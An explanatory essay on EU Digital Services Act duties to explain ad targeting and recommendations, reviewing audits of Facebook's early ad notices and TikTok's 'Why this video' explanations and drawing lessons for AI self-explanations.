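# What mandated ad-targeting explanations teach about requiring AI systems to explain themselves to users

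## How an ad reaches a person, and what the law requires platforms to say about it

Most large online platforms attach a small link, usually labelled "Why am I seeing this ad?", to each advertisement. The link opens a short notice that gives reasons such as the user's age, city or interests. Facebook introduced the first of these notices in 2014, according to Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, in *A Year Under the DSA* (2026), and Google and Twitter (now X) followed as complaints about opaque advertising grew. Some platforms also began to publish ad libraries, searchable public records of the ads they have shown. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online services, now requires platforms to show notices and the largest services to keep libraries. Researchers have tested both, and their results are useful to anyone who wants AI systems to explain their outputs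 to the people affected.

### Three processes behind one ad

Suppose Anna, a 29-year-old in Berlin, opens a social network and sees a local furniture shop's ad for a sofa. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) separates three processes that lead to her seeing it: data inference, audience selection, and the matching of users to ads.

The platform performs data inference. It collects raw data about Anna, such as the pages she likes, the posts she clicks on and her visits to other websites that carry its tracking code. It may add offline data from data brokers, such as loyalty card records. An algorithm then turns these data into attributes, such as "new mover" or an interest in home furnishing, that advertisers can pick from a menu. Andreou and colleagues collected 1,420 predefined attributes on Facebook across ten countries, and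 data brokers supplied 45% of those on offer in the United States at the time.

The shop chooses its audience on the platform's page for advertisers. It asks for people aged 25 to 40 in Berlin with an interest in home furnishing, and sets a bid and a goal, such as reaching as many people as possible. Instead of selecting by age, location and interest, it could upload its customers' email addresses and have the platform find the matching accounts (a custom audience), ask for people who resemble those customers (a lookalike audience), or target people who have already visited its website (retargeting). It could also ignore who Anna is and buy space next to videos about renovating flats (contextual advertising).

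When Anna opens the app, the platform matches ads to her by running an auction among the many advertisers whose requested audiences include her. The outcome depends on their bids and on the platform's predictions of how she will respond to each ad.

Anna saw the sofa ad for three reasons. She had liked two pages on interior design, from which the platform concluded that she cares about furniture. The shop wanted to reach people of her age, in her city, with that interest. And the sofa ad beat every other ad in the auction that evening. These reasons answer different questions. The shop's choices, for example, explain why Anna could see the ad, but not why she did. Plenty of other people in Berlin fitted the shop's instructions and never saw the sofa. And if a bank had bid slightly more, Anna would have seen a credit card ad instead, with no change in her profile or in the shop's instructions.

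Andreou and colleagues left matching out of their study. They argued that explaining it would require describing the platform's algorithm, all the competing advertisers and all the other users available at that moment. That is a fair practical reason, but leaving matching out now leaves more unexplained. Benzaamia and colleagues describe a shift in which platforms' AI systems, rather than advertisers, increasingly work out which attributes and interests matter. At the extreme, the shop enters a country and a budget, and the platform finds the buyers. A notice that the shop "wants to reach people in Germany" would then be true but tell Anna almost nothing.

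Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad. The platform then uses prediction and an auction to choose which of those people do see it, a step called delivery.

### The duty to show a notice

The DSA has applied to the first of the largest services since August 2023 and to online platforms in general since February 2024. Article 26(1), in the text that the Council of the EU adopted in 2022, requires platforms to ensure that each recipient of each specific ad can identify, "in a clear, concise and unambiguous manner and in real time", that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it. Under point (d), platforms must also provide "meaningful information" about the "main parameters used to determine the recipient" of the ad and, where users can change those parameters, tell them how. All this information must be directly and easily accessible from the ad, so a general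 passage in a privacy policy is not enough.

Platforms have a weaker duty to explain recommended posts and videos. Article 27 requires them only to describe in their terms and conditions how recommendations work in general, not to explain why a user was shown a particular post or video.

Under recital 68, the explanation should include the method used, for example whether the ad is contextual, and "where applicable, the main profiling criteria used". It should also tell the recipient about any means of changing those criteria. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of an EU law's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as interests, health or economic situation. An ad that involves no profiling still needs a notice. If Anna sees the sofa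 ad because she has just searched for "sofa", the platform ought to disclose the search term.

This wording does not limit the notice to targeting. The main parameters are those "used to determine the recipient", and recital 68 also calls for explanations of "the logic used to that end". In Anna's case, the platform's prediction did at least as much to determine the recipient as her age did. On a plain reading, delivery belongs in the notice whenever it was among the main reasons. But the word "main" is open to dispute. For recommender systems, Article 27 specifies that the main parameters include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Article 26 has no such sentence, so a platform can argue that it has to list only the advertiser's settings.

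### How specific a notice must be

A second gap in Article 26 concerns how specific the notice must be. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, give the example of an ad aimed at men under 30, where the notice could state exactly that or mention only the recipient's gender and age. They think the word "meaningful" points to the specific version, but they regard the required level of detail as unclear. Benzaamia and colleagues make the same distinction in their tests, where "based on your age" counts as broad and "aged 18–24" as precise.

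A man of 25 who reads "based on your age" under a job ad cannot tell whether the employer targeted all adults or excluded everyone over 30. If the explanation gave the exact age range, he could see the exclusion and complain about it.

The advertising industry's standard is much less specific. IAB Europe's *DSA Transparency Implementation Guidelines* (2024), from the trade association for digital advertising, reduce the main parameters to three yes-or-no signals: profiling, "basic advertising" (the page's content, the device, a rough location) and precise geolocation. The profiling signal must not include any detail about audience types. In the optional standard text for that signal, the user reads about "your similarity to groups of people that the ad is intended to reach", but not which groups. Anna and a pensioner in Munich could therefore see the same explanation for quite different ads.

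The design uses a common format because many websites fill their ad space through a chain of intermediaries, which have to pass the information along. The three signals also match purposes that consent banners already use, so users can refuse roughly what the notice lists. IAB Europe also lets platforms show more. Even so, it is hard to see how one fixed sentence for every profiled ad could satisfy a duty that the Act attaches to each ad and each recipient.

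Zard, Goga and colleagues, in *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board’s Guidelines 3/2025*, go further and warn of an "illusion of compliance" that could leave users worse off than before the Act. They want notices to give actual values, such as "location: Amsterdam", and to show the advertiser's criteria, the platform's inferences and the delivery factors separately. The law firm Freshfields, which advises companies, also suggests fairly specific wording, such as "Because you are located in Berlin."

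The best argument for brevity is that Article 26 itself requires information to be "concise" as well as meaningful. Andreou and colleagues noticed this tension before the Act existed. Someone checking for discrimination may need every attribute the advertiser used, but that list may overwhelm a user who is merely curious. A short notice with a link to the full list would serve both, at least for targeting.

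Regulators have not settled the matter. In *Interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, announced guidelines on how the Act fits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Zard and colleagues found that these guidelines cite the relevant articles and recitals but offer little concrete help in applying them. According to the think tank interface, codes of conduct should spell out some of the duties in more detail, but the codes are voluntary. Meanwhile, platforms choose for themselves. *The EU Digital Services Act* reports that when one of its two authors looked at his own notices in November 2024, Facebook listed a minimum age of 25 and named interests such as video games and graphic novels. LinkedIn mentioned his country, but he could not tell whether the advertiser had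 chosen that country or a larger region.

### The duty to keep a library

Article 39, by contrast, requires ad libraries, which Recital 95 describes as a way to help regulators and researchers, for instance in investigating illegal ads or disinformation. A library must be searchable by several criteria at once and open to automated queries, and it must keep each ad until one year after its last appearance. Each entry includes the ad, the advertiser, the payer, the dates the ad ran and the number of people it reached. The entry must also record whether the ad was "intended to be presented specifically to one or more particular groups" and, if so, the main parameters used, including any the advertiser used to exclude people.

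The word "intended" fits the shop's request for Berliners aged 25 to 40, but it fits delivery poorly, because a prediction made during an auction is not obviously anyone's intention to reach a group. Recital 95 is broader and calls for "both information about targeting criteria and delivery criteria". Benzaamia and colleagues conclude that the DSA "explicitly requires" libraries to disclose the platform's optimisation choices alongside the advertiser's. The recital supports them more clearly than the list in Article 39(2) does, so a platform contesting the point would start with that list.

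The two articles also differ on accuracy. Article 39 requires the provider to make "reasonable efforts to ensure that the information is accurate and complete", so an error in an ad library does not by itself prove a breach. Article 26 does not mention accuracy, but it requires platforms to ensure that recipients can "identify" the main parameters. Nobody can identify the real parameters from a false notice, so Article 26 seems to imply a duty to be truthful.

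Articles 26 and 39 also apply to different sets of companies. Article 26 covers online platforms, which store material for their users and spread it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt, unless their service is very large. Article 39 covers only very large online platforms and very large online search engines, meaning services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (about a tenth of the population) that the European Commission has designated. Article 26 does not mention search engines, and Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the Act does not settle whether a search engine is a hosting service, the wider class to which online platforms belong. A very large search engine that shows ads must therefore keep a library, but it is less clear whether it must show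 notices.

### Words for judging an explanation

For now, we consider only the shop's three criteria for the sofa ad: age 25 to 40, Berlin, and an interest in home furnishing. An explanation is complete if it lists every factor the shop used, and correct if it lists only factors the shop used. A notice that lists only "Berlin" is therefore correct but incomplete, while one that lists all three criteria plus "women" is complete but incorrect.

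A notice can be correct and still give the reader no useful information. Andreou and colleagues give the example of a notice that the advertiser targets people with Facebook accounts, which would be true of every reader.

Early Facebook notices opened with "One reason you're seeing this ad" and then gave other reasons that "may" apply. Andreou and colleagues call a notice misleading, rather than incorrect, if those other reasons include a criterion the advertiser never chose. They bought ads, compared the notices with their own settings, and found some misleading notices and many incomplete ones.

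Completeness also depends on whom the explanation is for. Suppose the shop targets people who are interested in furniture or have bought from it before. A complete explanation of the campaign must include both criteria, but a complete explanation of why Anna qualified needs only the one she meets.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, rather than something that only sounds plausible. If Anna sees an ad for a tent because she typed "tent" a minute ago, but the notice attributes the ad to her love of hiking, the notice is unfaithful even if she does love hiking. For ad targeting, "faithful" adds little to "correct" and "complete", because the advertiser's criteria form a finite list. The term is needed for systems such as language models, where nobody has a list of factors to compare the explanation with.

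A self-explanation is an account of an AI system's output by the system itself or the company that runs it, such as a chatbot's reasons for recommending a hotel. A platform's notice about one of its own ads is closely similar, unlike an outside researcher's account of the same ad.

Ad explanations are relevant to AI because they are a large, tested case of companies explaining automated choices to the people affected. Someone reading a chatbot's account of its own answer, or a bank's reasons for an automated refusal of credit (where separate legal rights to an explanation apply), is in Anna's position. The explanation comes from the same source as the outcome, and the reader has little to check it against. Outside researchers can test ad explanations by buying an ad, choosing its audience and comparing the resulting notice with those choices. This is called a known-input test, because the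 tester sets the inputs and so knows what a true explanation would have to contain. The method works well for targeting but much less well for delivery, where the researcher knows the bid and the settings but not the predictions or the competing ads. Delivery is also the part of advertising that most resembles the output of an AI system.

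## Facebook's first notices, tested with ads the researchers bought

Andreou and colleagues were the first to test a social network's ad notices using ads whose targeting they knew, and later researchers have used the same method. They presented the work at a security conference in February 2018, four years before the EU adopted the DSA. Facebook was explaining its ads voluntarily then, so nothing the researchers found was a breach of the DSA.

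### The extension and the campaigns

The researchers needed people who would receive their ads and pass on the notices, so they recruited 35 people among their co-workers and families to install a Chrome extension they had written. It recorded every ad its user saw on Facebook and fetched the ad's notice, gathering 26,173 different ads with their notices. This collection shows what notices looked like in ordinary use, but not whether they were complete or correct, because only the advertisers knew the targeting settings.

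So the team ran 135 ad campaigns of its own, using stock photos that suggested a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice. Each campaign had its own text so that nobody could confuse it with another. It was hard to get the ads shown to any of the 35 volunteers, so the researchers looked up which attributes Facebook had assigned to them and targeted those. In most campaigns they bid €25 per thousand views, while Facebook typically suggested €7 to €8. They also narrowed the audience to the city where most of the volunteers lived, or to an uploaded contact list. Campaigns with an audience of fewer than 20 people often failed, so the team padded the contact lists with strangers from public voter records and phone directories.

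Of the 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer. Those 96 gave the researchers 254 notices, from 14 people, to compare with the settings they had chosen for the ads.

### One audience and four users

The paper defines its terms with a small formal example. An advertiser asks for this audience:

(a1 AND a2) OR a3 OR NOT a4

Each symbol stands for an attribute on Facebook's menu. For the sofa shop, a1 could be an interest in furniture, a2 a recent move, a3 being engaged, and a4 owning a home. The shop then wants people who like furniture and have just moved, plus anyone who is engaged, plus anyone who does not own a home. Facebook has this information about four users, where the attributes numbered from 991 upwards play no part in the campaign:

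- U1 (Anna): a1, a2, a991, a992
- U2: a3, a993, a994
- U3: NOT a4, a995
- U4: a1, a2, a996

All four qualify. Anna and U4 like furniture and have moved, U2 is engaged, and U3 does not own a home.

A notice is personalised if its content depends on who reads it. A personalised notice would show Anna "interested in furniture" and "recently moved", and show U2 "engaged". Without personalisation, all four would see every criterion. Anna would learn from the personalised notice which criteria she met, but not that the shop was also looking for engaged people.

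A complete personalised notice for Anna lists a1 and a2, and a complete general notice lists all four criteria. A notice that lists only a1 is incomplete by either standard.

Notices are consistent if people who match the same criteria get the same reasons, so Anna and U4 should see identical notices, whatever else Facebook knows about them. Notices are deterministic if one person gets the same notice for every ad with the same targeting.

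The shop never chose an interest in camping (a997), so Anna's notice would be incorrect if it gave that interest as a definite reason. If it said only that the interest "may" be a reason, the researchers would classify the notice as misleading, which they treat as a separate category from correct and incorrect.

### One reason, usually the most common one

About three quarters of the notices gave a definite reason, for example that Acer "wants to reach people interested in" electronic music. These notices then listed possible reasons, which always concerned gender, age and location.

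The notices did well on some tests. When the team targeted people with either of two interests, and two volunteers each had a different one, each volunteer's notice named their own interest. In 61 of the 65 campaigns that reached more than one volunteer, everyone got the same explanation. In the other four, the explanations differed only because the recipients had different attributes. The notices were also mostly deterministic. Of the ads that the same person saw repeatedly, 3% came with more than one explanation, and in over half of those cases only the second part had changed.

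The notices were incomplete. In 79 campaigns, the researchers required recipients to have two attributes (51 campaigns) or three (28). Every volunteer who received one of these ads had all the required attributes, but each notice gave only one. None of the 26,173 notices in the wider collection gave more than one definite reason either.

The researchers then looked for the rule that determined which attribute a notice showed. The order in which they entered the attributes made no difference. Among attributes of the same type, the notice showed the one that the most Facebook users had. The team ran 23 campaigns that paired a common attribute with a rarer one of the same type, and all 52 resulting notices showed the common one. For instance, when an ad required interests in both "Video games" (915 million users) and "Photography" (659 million), the notice showed video games.

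When the types differed, Facebook seems to have ranked them. Its menu distinguished demographic attributes such as education or parenthood, interests, and behaviours such as travel, purchases or the phone a person uses. Advertisers could combine any of these with an uploaded contact list. In 61 campaigns that mixed types, demographic attributes always came first, then interests, then contact lists, and behaviours came last. The amount of evidence varies a good deal from pair to pair:

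| Types in the same campaign | Type shown in the notice | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic and interest | Demographic | 5 |
| Demographic and contact list | Demographic | 10 |
| Demographic and behaviour | Demographic | 7 |
| Interest and contact list | Interest | 38 |
| Interest and behaviour | Interest | 5 |
| Contact list and behaviour | Contact list | 4 |

(Campaigns with three types count in two rows.) No campaign broke the order, but only four show that contact lists outrank behaviours. The order is also unfortunate for users, because behaviours were the first type Facebook left out of a notice, and Andreou and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often considered behavioural attributes more sensitive than demographic ones.

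### How a true notice can hide the informative reason

Oana Goga, one of the researchers, later wrote in The Conversation that advertisers who typed "alcoholic" into Facebook's menu got "Alcoholics Anonymous" among the suggested interests. If an advertiser had asked for people interested in both video games and Alcoholics Anonymous, and the rule held, the notice would have given video games as the reason. That would be true, because the advertiser did want people interested in video games and the reader is one of them. The notice also allows for other reasons. But the reader shares an interest in video games with 915 million people, almost none of whom the advertiser was looking for, and would have no grounds to suspect that the advertiser had also selected Alcoholics Anonymous.

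Andreou and colleagues give an example in which 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have another. The second is more informative to show, because an advertiser that requires it excludes 99% of users, while one that requires the first excludes only 10%. By this measure, Facebook's rule picked the least informative attribute of its type.

An advertiser who knew the rule could exploit it by adding the attribute "Facebook access (mobile): all mobile devices", which about 2 billion users had. This would exclude hardly anyone but give Facebook something harmless to put in the notice. Facebook classed mobile device use as a behaviour, so this attribute would probably hide only other behaviours. To hide an interest, the advertiser would need a more common interest or any demographic attribute.

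Goga describes one such case, in which the team targeted an ad at volunteers using a list of their email addresses, plus the interests "Photography" and "Facebook". The notice mentioned only an interest in Facebook, which 1.3 billion people had. It left out photography and, more seriously, that the advertiser had picked the recipients individually.

Goga also suggests that an advertiser could conceal a campaign aimed at people with incomes below $20,000 by adding "interested in Facebook". This example fits the team's results less well, because Facebook's menu listed net worth and similar financial attributes as demographic, and demographic attributes took precedence over interests. The advertiser would probably have needed to add a common demographic attribute instead, which would have been almost as easy.

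### Exclusions, data brokers and a location nobody chose

Facebook also let advertisers exclude people who had a given attribute, but no notice in the collection mentioned an exclusion. The researchers ran three campaigns that combined an exclusion with a contact list, and the notices mentioned only the list.

Exclusions matter most for discrimination. In 2016, ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories that excluded African Americans, Hispanics and Asian Americans. Notices are badly suited to exposing such an ad. As a reporter observed in Mic's *Facebook knows way more about you than it admits*, people never see the ads that exclude them, so they have no notice to open. The people who do see the ad get a notice that omits the exclusion. The DSA now requires ad libraries to record exclusions. Libraries are a more promising place for this information, although a complete notice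 would include it too.

The notices also omitted attributes that came from data brokers. At the time, advertisers could select people by income, net worth or number of credit lines, using data that Facebook obtained from companies such as Acxiom. In three campaigns with an Acxiom attribute, the notice cited "data provided by Acxiom" without naming the attribute. The 78 notices in the wider collection that mentioned brokers also omitted the attribute. Anna could have learned that a broker's data was used, but not whether the advertiser had selected her by her income, her home or her donations to charity.

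Facebook told ProPublica that it treated these attributes differently because brokers also offered them on many other platforms, and that users who objected should contact the brokers. To opt out with one broker, Datalogix, users had to mail a written request with a copy of an identity document. A Facebook spokesperson pointed out to Mic that the notices did at least reveal the broker's involvement and link to its opt-out. Facebook never explained the attributes before removing them. In March 2018, during the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, the company announced that it would end broker targeting within six months, according to Axios' *Facebook shutting down third-party ad targeting tool* (2018).

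The notices also included a location that the researchers had not chosen. In 65 campaigns they used a contact list and one or two attributes but set no location. All the resulting notices still suggested that the advertiser may want "to reach people ages 18 and older who live" in or near a particular place. One volunteer's notice would give Paris and another's Saarbrücken, and the place always matched where the volunteer was at the time. The researchers suspect that Facebook filled in the reader's location whenever the advertiser had left it blank, but they do not think it did so to deceive anyone. Because of the word "may", these notices count as misleading rather than incorrect.

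A Facebook spokesperson told Quartz that the company was working on the location problem, and that it used "may" because its own algorithm could contribute reasons beyond the advertiser's selections. This fairly describes how Facebook delivers ads, but it does not justify the sentence in the notice, which was about what the advertiser wanted.

### The Ad Preferences page

A notice covered the advertiser's choice of attributes, while a separate page called Ad Preferences covered the earlier step, in which Facebook inferred them. The page listed attributes that Facebook had assigned to a user and gave a reason for each interest. The extension copied it every day. The volunteers had between 4 and 893 attributes, with a median of 153, and on average about 4% of them changed from one day to the next. The page showed no history, so a user who looked once a month would have missed most of the changes.

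The researchers call such a reason precise if the reader could reproduce the inference from it. By that standard, 97% of the 9,929 reasons they collected were imprecise. In nearly all of them, Facebook said that the user had liked a page, or clicked on an ad, "related to" the interest, without identifying which one. If Anna wanted Facebook to stop inferring an interest in furniture, she would not know which page to unlike. In most of the exceptions, Facebook named an app the user had installed.

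To check whether the reasons were correct, the team created a new account and used it only to like 22 pages about American politics and television shows. Facebook inferred 27 interests and attributed all of them to liked pages. The reasons were vague, but the team found no false ones in this small test.

The list of attributes was incomplete. Advertisers could reach volunteers through data-broker attributes, but none of these appeared on any volunteer's page. For 24 volunteers, the researchers also found 205 attributes that appeared in notices but never on the page. Some of these may have been added and removed between two daily copies of the page.

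### What a test with 35 users can prove

These volunteers do not represent Facebook's users. They were acquaintances of computer scientists, they lived in the United States and three European countries, and only 14 of them supplied the notices for ads whose targeting was known. This matters much less here than it would in a survey of opinions, because a single notice that leaves out a criterion refutes the claim that all of Facebook's notices are complete, whoever received it. More volunteers would have improved the team's chances of collecting a notice for each campaign, but would not have changed the finding that some notices were incomplete.

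However, Facebook never claimed that its notices were complete, since they began with "One reason" and went on to mention "other reasons". The more interesting findings are that the notices mentioned a location the researchers had not chosen, and that they followed a rule favouring common attributes. One clear example is enough to establish the first finding, and the researchers had examples from 65 campaigns. The rule is harder to establish because it is a general claim, which confirming cases cannot prove. If one campaign in ten had broken the rule, the researchers would still have had about a 9% chance of seeing no exception in 23 campaigns (0.9 to the power of 23), assuming that the campaigns were independent. They say that their results suggest the rule but do not conclusively prove it.

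The test also cannot show how often Facebook's notices left out real advertisers' sensitive criteria and showed common ones instead. That would require the settings of real campaigns, which the researchers did not have for the 26,173 ads they collected.

Even for their own ads, the researchers knew only the targeting criteria they had requested. Facebook's terms allowed it to broaden those criteria if it thought this would make the campaign more effective, so receiving an ad did not prove that a volunteer met them. The gap between the audience advertisers request and the people who see their ads has widened since machine learning began selecting much of the audience.

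### The case for short notices

Facebook's main defence was that users liked its notices short. Matt Hural, a product manager, told Quartz that in the company's tests people "prefer a few reasons why an ad was delivered", which they could use to adjust their settings. Andreou and colleagues partly agreed, writing in their conference slides that incomplete explanations are "not inherently bad" and that users may ultimately prefer them.

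But a preference for few reasons does not determine which ones to give. A notice that shows one attribute could show the rarest or the most sensitive instead of the most common, and be just as short. Neither choice is perfect. Playing tennis may be rarer than having a particular political leaning, but many people would rather know that an advertiser had used their politics, and what counts as sensitive varies from person to person. Still, it is hard to think of a reader who would be best served by seeing the most common attribute.

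Facebook's separate safeguard against advertisers exploiting the rule was to review every ad before publication and try to catch malicious ones. ProPublica's housing ad is evidence against relying on that review, at least as it worked in 2016. Facebook promised an automated system for spotting illegal discrimination only after the reporters had bought the ad.

Evidence from Twitter also casts doubt on the idea that users want so little detail. For *What Twitter Knows*, Wei, Stamos and colleagues (2020) asked 231 users to request their advertising data from Twitter, including the criteria behind each ad they had seen. The data contained 30 types of targeting, while Twitter's notices usually mentioned only interest and location. Participants then rated different notices for ads from their own data. About 49% found a notice in Twitter's style useful, and 41% said the same of one modelled on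 Facebook's. For three more detailed versions, the share was between 64% and 79%. The comparison probably favours long notices somewhat, because the researchers picked heavily targeted ads and showed each person several versions, which makes missing details easy to spot. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a general preference for notices that give only a few reasons.

In July 2019, Facebook itself moved towards fuller notices. Another product manager, Thulasi (2019), announced in *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads* that users would see more detailed targeting, including the interests that had matched them with an ad. Until then, according to the announcement, notices had "highlighted one or two of the most relevant reasons". If Facebook was still using the rule that Andreou and colleagues had found, those reasons may not have been the most relevant ones.

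In late 2020, González-Cabañas and co-authors (2021) tested the new version of the notice by aiming ads at three members of their own team, using 5 to 22 interests per campaign. For every ad the three identified, the notice exactly matched the audience the researchers had chosen. The full list of interests was one click away, so the first window could stay short.

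## TikTok's explanations of recommended videos

Some of what TikTok told people about why it had recommended a video to them was untrue. This is a plainer fault than those Andreou and colleagues found in Facebook's early notices, which left things out and gave hedged reasons that did not apply.

In December 2022, TikTok launched a tool labelled "Why this video" to explain recommendations in the For You feed, the stream of videos it selects for each user. A user who opened the share panel and tapped a question mark saw a few reasons why the video was recommended. TikTok's announcement (2022) listed four kinds of reason: the user's interactions (watching, liking, sharing, commenting or searching), accounts the user followed or might want to follow, recent posts from the user's region, and posts popular there. TikTok said that its system ran on "technical models" and that it had tried to make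 the details easier to understand by breaking them down into reasons like these.

### A reason for each ad, a general description for videos

No EU rule obliged TikTok to offer the tool. The European Commission designated TikTok a very large online platform on 25 April 2023, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), four months after the launch. Even for such platforms, Article 27 of the DSA requires only a general description of the recommender system in the terms and conditions and, where a platform offers several versions of its feed, a way for users to switch between them at any time. Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version that does not use profiling. TikTok introduced one in August 2023, according to *Towards transparent recommender systems* (Wengeler, Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues, 2025).

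The description in the terms can be very broad. In *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Chapman (2025) compared how platforms interpreted "main parameters" for their first audits under the Act. TikTok defined them as "broad categories of signals".

This duty is lighter than the one for ads for a practical reason. The furniture shop's criteria form a short list, which a platform can copy into a notice. But a recommender system combines hundreds of components, as Chapman notes, and may contain millions or billions of learned weights, so somebody has to decide what counts as a reason before anyone can write one down. Under this lighter duty, a platform that shows false reasons for its recommendations does not clearly breach Article 27, as long as the general description in its terms is accurate. Article 25, which prohibits deceptive interface design, might apply instead.

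### The account that never commented

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested TikTok's explanations with automated accounts (sockpuppets). Software scrolls through the feed and does only what the researchers programmed, so they have a full record of each account's activity. According to Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), who later tried to repeat several studies of the platform in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, some of the accounts did not engage with videos, while others liked videos, shared them or followed accounts. Mousavi and colleagues collected explanations where TikTok offered them and compared them with each account's behaviour and with data about the videos.

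TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account, even though that account had never posted a comment. Many other explanations also did not match what the accounts had done.

Nobody outside TikTok knows what makes two videos "similar", so a person who had once commented on a cooking video could hardly dispute the claim that they had commented on similar videos. But the claim is false for an account with no comments, however TikTok defines similarity. Adding a hedge like Facebook's "may" would not fix this, because the hedge would apply to whether the action influenced the recommendation, not to whether the user took it. TikTok's explanation was therefore incorrect, whereas Facebook's unrequested locations were misleading.

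The figure of 34% also rules out a rare glitch. For this account, the right figure was zero.

Generic reasons such as "This video is popular in your country" had a different problem. Mousavi and colleagues found that some of them appeared in every explanation. These reasons may often have been true. According to Mosnar and colleagues' summary, *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) found that TikTok personalised only about 30–50% of videos to the user's interests and interactions, so popularity may be a good explanation for many of the rest. But if Anna sees the same reason every time, she cannot tell which videos it really explains.

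### How a false reason could arise

Nobody outside TikTok knows why some explanations wrongly said that users had commented, but a category in the company's announcement may explain it. The announcement grouped watching, liking, sharing, commenting and searching together as "user interactions". If the software checked only whether a user had interacted in some way with similar videos, and then picked a stock phrase from that category, an account that had only watched videos could receive the phrase about comments. A reporter for dot.LA who tried the tool found short, repetitive phrases, and no explanation at all for many videos, which is consistent with a system of templates. Such a system could avoid this error by checking for a comment before displaying the phrase.

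Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, report that Mousavi and colleagues clicked "Share" to get each video's web address. They avoided this method themselves because TikTok might treat the click as a sign of interest. If it did, Mousavi and colleagues' test accounts were less passive than the researchers intended, but the accounts had still not commented.

The phrase might also have come from a prediction. Recommender systems commonly estimate how likely a user is to like, share or comment on a video, and use these estimates to rank videos. A separate program that writes the explanations could turn a high estimate for commenting into a sentence about past comments. The explanation would then be false but not arbitrary, because it would be based on an estimate the recommender had used. This is speculation, but a mix-up between the researchers' own accounts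 seems less likely, since none of the four types of account that Mosnar and colleagues list posted comments.

### What a record of behaviour can refute

The researchers programmed the accounts, so they know everything each account has done, but they do not know what led TikTok to recommend a particular video to it. The causes may include some of the account's actions, as well as other people's behaviour, the video's popularity and chance.

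If an explanation cites an action not in B, it is false, because an action that never happened cannot have caused the recommendation. If it cites an action in B, the researchers cannot tell whether that action is also in C. For example, an account might like twenty baking videos and then be shown another with the explanation "You liked similar videos." The account did like similar videos, but TikTok may have recommended this one because it was popular across the country.

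This makes the test weaker than the same test on ads. Andreou and colleagues chose the targeting criteria themselves, so they could find both reasons Facebook had left out and reasons it had added. Mousavi and colleagues could prove that TikTok had invented an action, but not that it had left out the decisive one.

TikTok could therefore have passed the test without explaining anything better. It could have looked up each user's history and suppressed any phrase that did not match. Every statement about the user would then be correct, but the explanations might be no more faithful than before. People who comment a lot may already have seen "You commented on similar videos" and found it true, even if TikTok's software had never checked.

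Vombatkere and colleagues suggest a more ambitious solution. They model how the videos in a feed relate to a user's earlier activity, and argue that their framework could generate detailed explanations of individual recommendations, which would be more specific than TikTok's phrases. But they acknowledge that they chose the model's features by intuition, and a good match between a video and Anna's history would not prove that TikTok's system had relied on that match.

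### Whether the "Not interested" button works

One purpose of an explanation is to help people change what they see. TikTok has offered a "Not interested" button since 2020, which does for videos roughly what Meta's "See less" control does for ads. Like the explanations, the button was not easy to find, because users had to open the share menu or press and hold the video.

Kaplan and colleagues tested the button with a technique that comes closer to measuring causes. They let one automated account build up a history on TikTok's mobile app, recorded the data sent to TikTok, and sent altered copies in the name of new accounts. TikTok then treated the new accounts as if they had watched the same videos. In a check with four clones, the researchers could not statistically distinguish the share of cooking videos in the clones' feeds from the share in the original's. They could therefore give several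 accounts the same history, make them behave differently, and compare what TikTok showed them next.

In the first experiment, all the cloned accounts had a history of watching cooking videos. Two kept watching them, two began skipping them, and two marked each one "Not interested". Each pair then received 400 recommendations. Cooking made up 30.5% of the videos for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that used the button. The share for accounts that used the button was not significantly different from that for accounts with no interest in cooking. The button therefore worked even though the accounts had watched each video before marking it.

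The researchers then ran five trials each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each trial, some accounts skipped the topic or used the button for 200 videos. Half of them then resumed watching the topic, and the other half carried on as before. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the accounts that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than those that did not.

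| Topic | Trials in which the button reduced the topic more than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The lower numbers for betting could easily be due to chance, since there were only five trials per topic. The pattern across all topics is more reliable, with 11 relapses in 15 trials after skipping and 5 in 15 after using the button.

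TikTok could reasonably reply that a feed should adapt when users change their minds. If Anna starts watching cooking videos again, she probably wants more of them. This defence is weaker for betting, because a person may watch a video and regret it, and may have pressed the button to guard against this. The accounts were also more persistent than most people would be, since they pressed the button after every video they saw on the topic. Kaplan and colleagues do not think their results contradict users who complain that the button does nothing. A statistically significant drop can still disappoint someone who expected the topic to vanish.

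These results show how the false explanations could mislead users who wanted to change their feeds. Someone who wanted fewer cooking videos and read "You commented on similar videos" would have concluded that comments were the problem. But in the first experiment, no account commented on anything, and skipping cooking videos was enough to roughly halve their share of the feed. Telling users that their viewing affected their recommendations would have been far more useful.

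However, cloning still cannot explain why a single video was recommended. The skipping accounts received 64 cooking videos out of 400, against 122 for the accounts that kept watching. Continued watching therefore accounts for roughly half of the 122, but nobody can identify which ones.

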